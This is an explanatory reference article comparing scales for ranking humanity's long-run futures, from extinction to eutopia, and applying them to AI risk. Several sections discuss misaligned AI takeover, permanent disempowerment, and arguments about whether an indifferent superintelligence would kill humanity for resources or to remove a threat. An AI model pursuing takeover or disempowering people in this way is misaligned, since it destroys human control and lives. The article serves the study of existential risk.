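# Levels of long-run human safety, from bare survival to extreme flourishing, and how they frame AI risk

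## What does it mean to rank humanity's long-run futures by safety?

A ranking of humanity's long-run futures orders the ways history could turn out over thousands or millions of years, from worse than extinction to close to the best that people could achieve. Philosophers developed most of these rankings to study existential risk, the risk that humanity loses most of what its future could hold. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) rely on such a ranking, often without naming it, whenever they describe an outcome as safe or catastrophic. There is no standard ranking. The published scales measure different things and differ on how large a loss must be to count as a catastrophe.

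Whether a future counts as safe depends on what one wants to protect. Suppose advanced AI could lead to three outcomes. In the first, an AI system kills everyone. In the second, people live long and comfortable lives, but AI systems make every decision that matters and nobody can take that power back. In the third, humans steer a rich and peaceful civilisation that still wastes most of what it could achieve, perhaps because it treats conscious software as property. Someone who counts deaths will object only to the first outcome. Someone who values self-government will also reject the second. Someone who compares each outcome with the best possible future may conclude that the third loses nearly as much as the first.

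Public debate about AI mixes these standards. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The worries it lists range from economic obsolescence and disempowerment, through losses of freedom and dignity, to human extinction. Disempowerment here means that humans stay alive but permanently lose the ability to shape their own future. The statement lists it separately from extinction, and ranking futures requires deciding how far apart two such outcomes are.

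### Events and lasting states

A ranking of long-run futures concerns the condition that follows an event such as a war, a pandemic or a coup, and how long that condition lasts. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) contrasts existential catastrophes with the Boxing Day tsunami of 2004. The tsunami counts as a catastrophe partly because of the deaths it caused, which people naturally regard as part of the event itself. An existential catastrophe does most of its damage later, over the whole future that humanity would otherwise have had.

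Greaves gives several examples in which humanity survives. A nuclear war or a pandemic could leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds advanced civilisation. An oppressive regime could use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change could permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer.

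Two invented cases show why permanence matters. In the first, a plague kills nine in ten people, more than seven billion, and the survivors rebuild within five hundred years. In the second, a bloodless coup installs a miserable dictatorship that lasts as long as humans do. If humanity would otherwise have had a million good years ahead of it, the plague spoils at most 0.05% of that time and the coup spoils nearly all of it. The plague's deaths are still terrible, but the death toll is a poor guide to how much of the future is lost.

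Permanence is also hard to recognise at the time. As Greaves points out, an observer writing shortly after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain the regime would last, however solid it looked. Ranking a real event therefore requires a forecast. Writers on AI policy face the same difficulty. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a proposal to judge such cases on two axes, severity and persistence. A system that escapes its restrictions for an afternoon may do severe damage and still score low on persistence.

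For most of history, no one could achieve permanence on this scale. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, gives three reasons in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025): rulers die, they cannot fix the values of the next generation, and they cannot build institutions that reliably pursue their goals after death. Advanced AI could remove all three limits. A dominant state could train an AI system to enforce a constitution and give it command of the army and police. The state could store copies of the system in many places, so that no single accident or attack could destroy it, and periodically reload the original to check whether the working versions had drifted from their first instructions.

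The result is usually called lock-in, a state of values, institutions or power that has become effectively permanent. MacAskill prefers a more exact definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which lock-in is the moment when a feature of the world goes from being notably uncertain in the long run to having far fewer likely outcomes. The feature can keep changing afterwards. If one country gains lasting dominance over all others, its form of government may change many times, but the range of likely futures has permanently narrowed.

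Human choices alone can cause lock-in, but the route that worries AI researchers most begins with misaligned AI, meaning an AI system whose goals differ from what its developers or humanity would want. An AI takeover happens when such systems gain control of the world against the wishes of the humans they displace. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that enough disruption could also make humans lose control without any AI system gaining it.

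An AI takeover could lead to more than one lasting state. MacAskill expects that the AI systems would probably build a growing civilisation of their own, whether they had killed humanity or only disempowered it. The introduction to the *Better Futures* series (MacAskill, 2025) nevertheless ranks misaligned takeover alongside extinction, as a future of roughly zero value. That ranking depends on a judgement about how good the AI civilisation would be, and someone who expected it to be full of flourishing minds would rank it higher.

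### Existential catastrophe and existential security

The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it ends Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or if it permanently and drastically destroys that life's potential to develop in desirable ways. Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Potential means how good humanity's future could still become, and it can be lost without anyone dying.

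Ord sorts existential catastrophes by the outcome they make permanent: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a civilisation in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). He uses "humanity" to cover more than one biological species, so humanity would continue if people gave rise to new kinds of moral agents or changed themselves so much that biologists would classify them as a different species. Extinction therefore means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it.

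The opposite condition is existential security, a lasting state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is very low. The requirement that it last is demanding, because any constant risk, however small, makes catastrophe nearly certain over a long enough period. In a calculation by Ord, which the post *What is existential security* reproduces, humanity cuts the risk to 1% per century and holds it there. It would then survive for another hundred centuries on average, about 5% of the time that humans have existed so far. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for a hundred centuries and roughly 1 in 23,000 for a thousand.

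If the risk instead falls by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on, the risks form a geometric series whose sum is 1% ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10%. The chance of surviving indefinitely is the product 0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × …, which Ord puts at about 90.46%. The total risk stays finite because the risk shrinks fast enough each century, whereas a constant risk adds up without limit.

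Ord thinks a steady decline in risk may be easier to achieve than it sounds, because a good institution for managing danger lowers the risk in many centuries at once, and humanity may eventually run out of new dangerous technologies to invent. The post adds that the risk need not keep falling forever if it is already tiny. A constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1% over a trillion years.

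Existential security keeps good futures possible but does not bring any of them about. Ord treats it as the first phase of a longer strategy, followed by a "long reflection" in which humanity works out what to aim for, and then by a phase in which it tries to achieve that. A permanent dictatorship might face very little further danger, but it would not be secure in this sense, because the potential worth protecting would already be lost.

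### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

Ord's and Bostrom's definitions identify a class of disasters but do not measure how good the surviving futures are. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, provides a scale for this, which all the later comparisons here use. Extinction has a value of 0, and the best feasible future has a value of 1. The best feasible future is defined as the 99.99th percentile of possible futures, as a very well-informed forecaster would judge them.

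A gamble fixes every value in between. Take some future *F*, and imagine a lottery that yields the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. Adjust *p* until the lottery and a guarantee of *F* are exactly equally good. The value of *F* is then *p*:

*v(F)* = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

*How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of the essay, compares two options. The first is the certainty of what Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia, a free, peaceful, abundant and happy society of about a hundred billion people. The second is a lottery with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction in a few hundred years. They report that their intuition strongly favours the first, and anyone who agrees must value common-sense utopia above 0.1 on a scale where that extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1.

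The exact figure is the chance of the best future at which a person finds the lottery and the utopia equally good. If someone prefers the utopia when that chance is 20%, is indifferent at 30%, and prefers the lottery at 40%, common-sense utopia is worth 0.3 to them. Going from extinction to that utopia would gain 0.3, and going from the utopia to the best feasible future would gain another 0.7. Moorhouse and MacAskill ultimately distrust their intuition. They think the 10% lottery is the better prospect, which puts the utopia below 0.1.

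The same method can assign values to futures worse than extinction. If extinction is as good as an even chance of a terrible future or the best feasible one, the terrible future has the value −1, because the average of −1 and the best future's 1 is 0, the value of extinction. The scale has no fixed minimum, and on some moral views the worst futures are much further below 0 than the best one is above it.

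A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing a future that scores near 0 as barren or hollow. Such a future could be wildly better than the present world, with real joy and freedom, and still achieve only a tiny fraction of what was possible. A score also doesn't justify gambling, since a person may judge that a lottery has the higher value and still hold that it would be very wrong to impose that risk on everybody else.

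Moorhouse and MacAskill name two thresholds on the scale. A mostly-great future has at least 50% of the value of the best feasible one, and a near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90%. Crossing either threshold adds no extra value, so a rise from 10% to 20% is worth exactly as much as a rise from 45% to 55%.

Some moral views are incompatible with a scale of this kind. The method requires that any two prospects be comparable, and that the comparisons obey John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's other axioms for expected utility. Someone who thinks that certain pairs of futures are incomparable therefore cannot fill in the numbers. Neither can someone who thinks that no chance of a good outcome, however high, could offset the slightest risk of certain evils. That view violates the continuity axiom, which requires that for any outcome between a better and a worse one, some lottery between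 those two be exactly as good. Other people deny that futures can be good or bad from an impartial standpoint at all.

Even people who accept the method may disagree about the zero point. Greaves notes that totalism, the view that a population's value is the sum of the welfare in every life, naturally leads to the conclusion that extinction would be an enormous loss. That conclusion is much less clear on views that care mainly about benefits to particular people, or that give relieving suffering strong priority over creating happiness. Some people who do add up all welfare think humans harm other animals so much that early human extinction would be an improvement. For them, 0 still marks extinction, but many futures that most people would welcome fall below it.

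### The levels in one table

The table is a summary made for this reference, and no published ranking has exactly these rows. The order is only approximate in the middle because the rows use different criteria. Bare survival is about who is alive and disempowerment is about who makes decisions, while the top rows are only about how valuable the future is. A disempowered humanity cared for by a generous AI might therefore have a more valuable future than a free humanity living in ruins.

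| Level | Lasting state | Value (extinction = 0, best feasible future = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than extinction | Suffering outweighs everything good, possibly on an astronomical scale | Below 0 |
| Extinction | No humans remain, and no morally valuable successor replaces them | 0 |
| Bare survival | Some humans live on, but civilisation never recovers or only a remnant persists | Usually close to 0 |
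| Survival without control | Humans live, perhaps comfortably, but can never again shape their own future | Disputed; depends on what the AI systems or rulers in charge do |
| Comfortable but limited | Humans steer a free and prosperous civilisation, such as common-sense utopia | Above 0 on most views; how far above is disputed |
| Mostly-great | Humanity achieves most of what it feasibly could | At least 0.5 |
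| Near-best (eutopia) | Humanity achieves nearly everything it feasibly could | At least 0.9 |

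## Which scales have been proposed, and what do they measure?

Writers have mainly sorted humanity's long-run futures by the path humanity takes, by how much value the future contains, or by who survives and who is in control.

### Stages and paths

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. The classes depend on whether humanity reaches technological maturity, which he defines as productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build artificial minds.

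Three questions are enough to classify a future. The first is whether humanity ever reaches technological maturity. A future in which humanity dies out first counts as extinction, and one in which it survives but never matures counts as permanent stagnation. If humanity does mature, the second question is whether it does so in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Dismally" means that it can realise only a small part of the value it could have had, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix this later. Such a future is a flawed realisation. If the start is good, the third question is whether something later ruins humanity's prospects permanently. This outcome is called subsequent ruination. A civilisation that achieves a reasonably large part of its potential and then ends with the heat death of the universe counts as a success.

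Permanent stagnation takes three forms. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present technology and never regains it. In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and recovers endlessly. Bostrom doubts that such a cycle could last, because its cause would have to make civilisation collapse every time without ever killing everyone. Many people would not recognise the third form, plateauing, as a catastrophe. For example, a stable world government might block further technological change while its citizens live in peace, somewhat better off than people today. Bostrom still counts this as an existential catastrophe, since mature technology could have supported vastly more lives, and better ones.

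Flawed realisation has two forms. In "unconsummated realisation", humanity develops mature technology but uses it badly. Bostrom's example is a world in which machines replace biological intelligence but have no conscious experience, so there is great wealth but arguably nobody to enjoy it. A world full of minds far less happy than they could have been would also qualify. In "ephemeral realisation", humanity uses its technology well at first, but the arrangement is bound to decay, perhaps because rival factions waste resources in a race to colonise space.

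Early results are a poor guide to whether a realisation is flawed. A newly mature civilisation would control one planet and perhaps some of its surroundings, and Bostrom estimates that it would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually use. A delay of several million years would therefore waste little of that potential, far less than a small but permanent inefficiency would.

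Bostrom regards all four of his classes as comparably serious, so they do not form a ranking. Extinction and permanent stagnation are matters of fact, but identifying flawed realisation or subsequent ruination requires a judgement about value, so two people who agree on every fact about a future may still classify it differently. Because the test for extinction is factual, Bostrom accepts the odd consequence that premature extinction counts as an existential catastrophe even where some moral theory would call it relatively benign.

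Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, treat the future as a curve drawn over the whole period in which civilisation could exist. They distinguish four classes of trajectory:

- **Status quo:** civilisation stays broadly similar to its present state.
- **Catastrophe:** one or more events cause it significant harm.
- **Technological transformation:** radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course.
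- **Astronomical:** it expands beyond Earth into the accessible parts of the cosmos.

They doubt that any status quo trajectory can last. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable within a few hundred million to a few billion years, and they expect civilisation to die out or transform itself well before then.

The classes can overlap, because a technological breakthrough might cause a catastrophe or open the way into space. A catastrophe trajectory can also end well. In one path that Baum and colleagues describe, the survivors lose both agriculture and industry, recover them one after the other, and eventually expand into space. A civilisation that never suffered the catastrophe could reach the same outcome. A trajectory's class is therefore based on what happens along the way, and may be a poor guide to how good the final state is.

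Baum and colleagues leave the vertical axis of their graphs unlabelled because people disagree about what to plot. It could show population, economic output, total wellbeing, average wellbeing or the condition of the worst off. The choice can determine whether a curve rises or falls. If a population doubles while average wellbeing drops by a third, total wellbeing rises by a third (2 × ⅔ = 4⁄3). Baum and colleagues add that total wellbeing may already be negative if it includes farm animals, since people slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012.

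The curve tracks "human civilization", which here means any civilisation that traces back to the present human population, including one led by machines that humans engineered. The curve could therefore rise long after humans had died out, if a society of AI systems were thriving.

### Scales of value

Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a seven-bin scale in 2022 that sorts futures by value alone. Each bin's benchmark refers to the whole "universe-shard", the part of the universe that a civilisation from Earth could reach before meeting the cosmic horizon or the defended borders of an advanced alien civilisation. The percentages below are Soares's rough guesses, converted from odds, for an imaginary world in which humans never build superintelligence.

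| Bin | Benchmark | If humans keep control | If aliens or their AI may take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% | 3% |
| Weak Utopia | Loses 5% or more, but is at least as good as a reachable universe full of glorious human civilisations | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as a reachable universe full of lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 3% | 21% |
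| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good, no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% | 15% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience | 7% | 42% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but not close to the worst possible | 1% | 3% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | About 0% | About 0% |

The last column combines three possibilities: humans keep control (20%), evolved aliens take over (50%), or AI built by aliens takes over (30%). Soares describes all his numbers as off-the-cuff, but his forecast depends heavily on who ends up in charge, with the combined chance of the two utopias falling from about 82% to about 18%.

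He is far more pessimistic about misaligned AI built by humans. By default, he expects it to kill everyone and fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular structures of no value, his example of Unconscious Meh. Much of this assessment depends on his view that such systems would almost never be conscious. If someone built hundreds of random, unrelated superintelligent systems, he thinks there is roughly a 90% chance that fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious. He puts Strong Dystopia below 0.5% in every scenario he considers.

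At the other extreme, Soares treats utopia as practically certain if humans manage to aim superintelligence at what they would ideally want. *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* replies that this may be true only under very strong definitions of alignment. People could still give poor instructions to an AI system that reliably follows them. The dispute is partly verbal, because alignment guarantees a good outcome if the definition of "aligned" includes one.

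The benchmarks also make a future's bin depend heavily on its size. Suppose a population of ten billion wonderfully happy people lives on Earth for as long as it remains habitable and never uses any other star. On a view that adds up the welfare in every life, they produce a minute fraction of the value in the Pretty Good benchmark, so their world falls into one of the two Meh bins. Someone who thinks that extra happy lives add little could place it much higher. Soares and Bensinger build no theory of value into the bins, so readers have to apply their own.

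The bins do not line up exactly with the scale from 0 to 1. Strong Utopia begins at 95% of potential value, a little above the 90% that Moorhouse and MacAskill require for a near-best future. The zero points also differ, because Soares and Bensinger compare the bottom bins with an empty universe, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill set extinction at 0. Human extinction would not necessarily leave the universe empty, since animals might keep suffering on Earth and aliens might settle the stars that humans would have used.

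Soares and Bensinger separate the value of an outcome from its cause. They list the causes as four scenarios: well-directed superintelligence, humans without superintelligence, aliens with superintelligence, and misaligned AI. Any scenario can in principle lead to an outcome in any bin.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has sketched four long-run outcomes without that separation: utopia, dystopia, "middling worlds" and "paperclipping". The last term comes from a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky (2022) called for research on questions that could help humanity through the arrival of advanced AI, including how to value different long-run outcomes relative to each other.

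A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that three of these categories describe how good a world is, while paperclipping describes how it came about, through misaligned AI. A universe of paperclips is neither wonderful nor terrible, so it already belongs among the middling worlds. Misaligned AI might also produce a dystopia or, on some definitions of alignment, even a utopia. The list also has no separate category for extinction, although many moral theories would distinguish it sharply from other middling worlds.

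The objection is sound, and it matters for forecasting. If misaligned AI has its own category, a forecaster can give it a 30% chance without saying how the future goes in those cases. Crossing seven bins with four scenarios would require the forecaster to specify this.

*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, also combines different kinds of information. Its five worlds are AI-Fizzle, Futurama, AI-Dystopia, Singularia and Paperclipalypse. AI-Fizzle is named for what becomes of the technology, and AI-Dystopia for how people fare. This is less of a problem here because the paper aims to sketch scenarios, without ranking them or giving probabilities. Aaronson and Barak also expect that humanity could move from one world to another over time, so the worlds need not be lasting states.

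### Survival and control

Two newer schemes start from what happens to humans. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, divides outcomes into eutopia, disempowerment and extinction. In *Levels of Doom*, Nesov (2025) complains that people argue past each other because they use "doom" for both disempowerment and extinction.

People also don't specify which point in time they are judging. A commenter on Nesov's post recalls a poll about a future in which everyone now alive has a happy life and dies of old age, but no more children are born. Billions of contented people would still be alive after twenty years, but probably nobody would be after 150.

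Disempowerment differs from extinction in that some humans survive. The line between disempowerment and eutopia is harder to draw. In Nesov's eutopia, biological humans have the resources and freedom to become far more capable beings, with "no hard ceiling on relevance in the long run". They can also remain ordinary humans and keep a reasonable share of resources. A world is not a eutopia if AI systems let a few former humans become powerful but keep them in ornamental roles, or if people die of old age against their will.

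This use of "eutopia" differs from Moorhouse and MacAskill's, because a civilisation could give all its members that freedom and still achieve far less than 90% of the best feasible value.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, replace the single line of levels with what they call a family of endpoints. Human extinction means no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. Irreversible civilisational collapse means humanity has permanently lost the capacity it needs for a viable civilised future, though people may still be alive. Permanent disempowerment, the third endpoint, can occur even if humanity remains numerous and prosperous.

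They describe any state of the world with three separate entries:

(*biological survival*, *civilisational capacity*, *human agency*)

The entries need not share a scale and cannot be added into a total. Agency runs from 0 to 1, but the numbers only indicate a direction and are not calibrated measurements. A single reading cannot show whether a loss is permanent. For example, two societies may have lost the same factories and institutions, but only one may still know how to rebuild.

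The endpoints can occur together, which complicates estimates of total risk. Suppose that an AI disaster brings a 5% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of permanently losing civilisational capacity and a 10% chance of permanently losing agency, and that extinction counts as losing both capacity and agency. The chance of avoiding all three is then between 85% and 90%, because both 10% risks already include the 5% chance of extinction. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each endpoint would give 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 77%, which is too low. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn against multiplying such figures without evidence that the endpoints are independent.

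Unlike Ord and Bostrom, Sienicki and Sienicki use a strictly biological test for extinction. They acknowledge the difference and assume that, in the disasters they study, no successor would preserve what mattered about humanity's future.

### One test case on every scale

In a hypothetical future, a misaligned superintelligence takes over the world and keeps ten billion humans alive on Earth. They are healthy and content and have children, but can never overrule the AI or leave. The AI converts every other star system it can reach into machines that calculate the digits of π. None of the machines is conscious, and nobody will ever use the results.

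For Bostrom, this is a flawed realisation. He uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which can include the AI, so humanity reaches technological maturity but then wastes nearly all of its potential. If people had already reached maturity with good prospects before they lost control, the case would be a subsequent ruination. It could still be a flawed realisation if the ten billion people were killed, because Bostrom also puts his world of unconscious machines without biological intelligence in that class.

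Baum and colleagues' trajectories would class the AI takeover case as both a technological transformation and an astronomical expansion. Civilisation's physical size would grow steeply for billions of years, while the human population would stay flat. Whether the case is also a catastrophe trajectory depends on whether the loss of self-government counts as significant harm to civilisation.

The case falls under Unconscious Meh in Soares and Bensinger's bins, at least for someone who adds up value across the whole reachable universe. A universe of π machines with no human survivors would fall into the same bin. In Karnofsky's list, the case counts as paperclipping if we classify it by its cause, but as a middling world if we classify it by its value.

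Nesov would call it disempowerment, because the humans have no path to becoming anything more than the AI's wards. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's scheme, the humans survive biologically but permanently lose their agency. Civilisational capacity is harder to judge. Schools and hospitals may run smoothly, but after a few generations people might be unable to operate them without the AI.

The table compares the scales, with the test case in the last column.

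| Scale | Value | Control | Population | Cause or path | Test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Only after technological maturity | No | Only whether intelligent life survives | Yes: the stage at which things go wrong | Flawed realisation |
| Baum and colleagues | Possible vertical axis | No | Possible vertical axis | Yes | Transformation and astronomical expansion |
| Soares and Bensinger | Yes | No | No | Listed separately | Unconscious Meh |
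| Karnofsky | Yes, except for paperclipping | No | No | Only for paperclipping | Paperclipping or middling |
| Nesov | Not directly | Yes | Only whether humans survive | No | Disempowerment |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | No | Yes | Only whether humans survive | No | Permanent disempowerment |
| Moorhouse and MacAskill | Yes | No | No | No | Barely above 0 |

### One dimension or several?

A single line of levels is useful because it always yields a ranking, which policy choices often require. Anyone who can say how good each future is, all things considered, can put them in order. That judgement can include survival and self-government, so someone who cares about self-government can rate the test case lower because nobody there is free.

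The test case also shows that a single scale can obscure differences most people would consider important. Bostrom cites 10³⁴ years of biological human life as a lower bound on what the accessible universe could support. Ten billion people living on Earth for a billion years would have 10¹⁹ years of life between them. If every year of life counts equally, their world achieves at most one part in 10¹⁵ of what was possible. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between keeping all of them alive and killing all of them would appear no earlier than the fifteenth decimal place.

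Separate entries for survival, capacity and agency make that difference obvious, but they often don't produce a ranking. One future clearly ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every entry and better on at least one. A humanity well cared for by an AI may do better on capacity than a free humanity living in ruins, but it does worse on agency, so neither ranks above the other. Choosing between them requires deciding how much comfort and security to give up for freedom, the same kind of value judgement that ranking futures on a single line requires from the start.

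Sienicki and Sienicki's three endpoints concern human survival and control, but a complete description also has to cover how every other mind fares and how much of the possible value anyone achieves. A large, capable and self-governing humanity could avoid all three endpoints while keeping trillions of conscious computer programs in misery. Bostrom might well class that outcome as a flawed realisation, and on some views it would be worse than extinction.

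We therefore need several dimensions to describe a future, but a single scale of value to choose between futures. People with opposed moral views can usually agree on whether anyone is alive and whether humans can still overrule the AI, even if they would never agree on how to score a future's value between 0 and 1. Facts about survival and control can be used directly in a forecast or a law, but a claim that one surviving future is better than another also needs a theory of value.

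## What counts as bare survival, and would an AI takeover leave anyone alive?

Greaves shows that counting members of *Homo sapiens* gives the wrong answer, in several cases, about whether humanity has survived. The lowest levels of a ranking therefore depend on what has to survive.

### From the human species to its successors

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. The first problem with this definition is that extinction is inevitable, because the heat death of the universe would eventually end humanity even if it survived everything else. No decision made today could change that, so the definition is useful only if it is limited to premature extinction.

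The biological species is also the wrong thing to track, which suggests replacing "the human species" with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth". Our descendants might evolve into a different species, as Ord's broad use of "humanity" already allows, or we might be replaced by genetically enhanced people, AI systems or a mutated competitor species. Greaves argues that, from an impartial standpoint, none of this need be a catastrophe if the successors share the two properties that make human extinction especially serious. One is sentience, since humans have a greater capacity for wellbeing than most animals. The other is intelligence, which has let humans raise their numbers and living standards and might let them settle space.

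But location has no moral importance in itself. If Earth became uninhabitable after people had built equally good settlements on other planets, that would not be an existential catastrophe. An unrelated alien civilisation thriving elsewhere, though, would not make up for the loss of all life that originated on Earth. Greaves therefore settles on the phrase "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

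Even this definition has trouble with a case in which an AI without consciousness takes over and humanity dies out, but the AI then creates vast numbers of beings with good lives. Greaves says this need not be an existential catastrophe, because it matters more fundamentally that large numbers of beings with high welfare exist throughout the long future.

Many people would still mourn humanity in that future, and Greaves's impartial standpoint does not require them to stop. But some of the disagreement about AI successors is factual. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares sympathize with people who distrust prejudice against AI, but object that a rush to superintelligence would ruin those people's hopes as well as kill everyone now alive.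 Soares expects most such systems to lack consciousness, so he would not expect them to qualify as successors on Greaves's test.

Individual deaths are also hard to define, because an advanced AI might scan people's brains and run them as software, a process called uploading. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt counts an upload as a death unless the person consented or would accept it on reflection. He also counts as dead anyone whose brain an AI rewires to approve of it. He defines extinction as a takeover leaving every human dead within 300 years, and excludes cases where people make an informed choice to die out or to turn themselves into something very unlike humans.

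The contented but childless world from the poll on Nesov's post would therefore count as extinction if an AI takeover caused it, even if the AI never killed anyone.

### Why an indifferent AI would kill everyone

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers an AI that is indifferent to humans. The biosphere contains energy and materials that such an AI could use for its own projects. Abundant resources elsewhere would not protect Earth, because the AI could harvest both the asteroids and the biosphere. It could also kill people indirectly, since Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors.

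Humans might also be a threat to the AI, because having built one superintelligence, they could build another. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill them than to monitor them forever. One commenter replies that monitoring would also take few resources, since running several superintelligent police systems for every person would use little compared with keeping that person alive.

Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses are kept because people like having them around. An AI would likewise keep humans if it preferred having them around to anything else it could make from their atoms. But Soares thinks that giving an AI even a tiny amount of the right kind of concern, and making that concern last as the AI grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

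He argues that an indifferent AI would kill everyone, and that the AI will probably be indifferent. His critics mostly accept the first claim and dispute the second.

### One part in 2.2 billion

Sparing humanity would cost a superintelligence very little. Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and orbits about 150 billion metres from the Sun. It blocks a disc of sunlight with area π*R*², while at that distance the Sun's light has spread over a sphere with area 4π*d*². Earth's share is therefore:

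π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI could build a Dyson sphere (a shell or swarm of collectors around the Sun) with a gap for Earth and still capture almost all the light. Human bodies use about 100 watts each, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output.

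People who expect an AI to spare humanity think these fractions settle the question, because even a very weak motive would be enough. If an AI were willing to devote a millionth of its resources to keeping humans alive, that would be about two thousand times what it would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not spare Earth just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77.18 is of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who would like it. Letting that sunlight reach Earth would leave an AI with very slightly less energy, so it would do so only if it valued something on Earth. If it did care about humans, their survival would not depend on the Solar System being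 large, because a small fraction of the sunlight that already reaches Earth could power every human body.

The book's supplement *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* points out that few people put out sugar for the nearest anthill, though the amount needed to keep it well fed is trivial. It adds that the gap in the collectors would take some engineering, because the AI would have to keep it aligned with Earth as the planet moved and direct the collectors' waste heat away so that it did not cook the planet.

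The reply refutes the claim that humans are safe simply because space is big, but it doesn't show that an AI would have no reason to spare them. Yudkowsky uses the Arnault analogy only to make the first point.

An AI would probably lose more from delay than from the lost sunlight. At full speed, its industry might boil the oceans to cool its computers, so to keep people alive it might first have to build shelters and move everyone into them. In the meantime, the expansion of the universe would carry some galaxies permanently out of reach. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of its eventual resources. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher commenting on Soares's essay, guesses that the AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth by killing humans.

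A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objects that a billionth of the reachable universe might still be an entire galaxy. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might mildly prefer that humans survive but prefer the extra galaxy more. Greenblatt replies that he has in mind an AI that would give up a certain share of its resources, however many it turned out to have.

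The two kinds of concern can lead to different outcomes as an AI's resources grow. Suppose that sparing humanity means giving up a billionth of all reachable galaxies, and that an AI values human survival as much as one galaxy. If it adds up value, it spares humanity when it can reach half a billion galaxies, because it loses only half a galaxy. If it can reach a trillion, it would lose a thousand galaxies, so it lets humanity die. An AI that always reserves a millionth of its resources for humans would spare them in both cases.

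Greenblatt concedes that an AI interested only in the final arrangement of matter would not keep humans alive, but he doubts that all advanced minds would be like that. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

### Where a reason to spare humans might come from

Christiano expects AI systems to have messy preferences, as people do, and thinks some of these could easily favour the civilisation that built them. People spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, about $100 a year, on protecting nature, helping strangers and honouring gods they are fairly sure do not exist. In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*, another essay by Soares, Christiano adds that humans care slightly about what other creatures want, even when those creatures are powerless.

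Humans are only one example, and their kindness did not come from the kind of training AI companies use. But the example makes it hard to be nearly certain that an AI would have no such concern at all.

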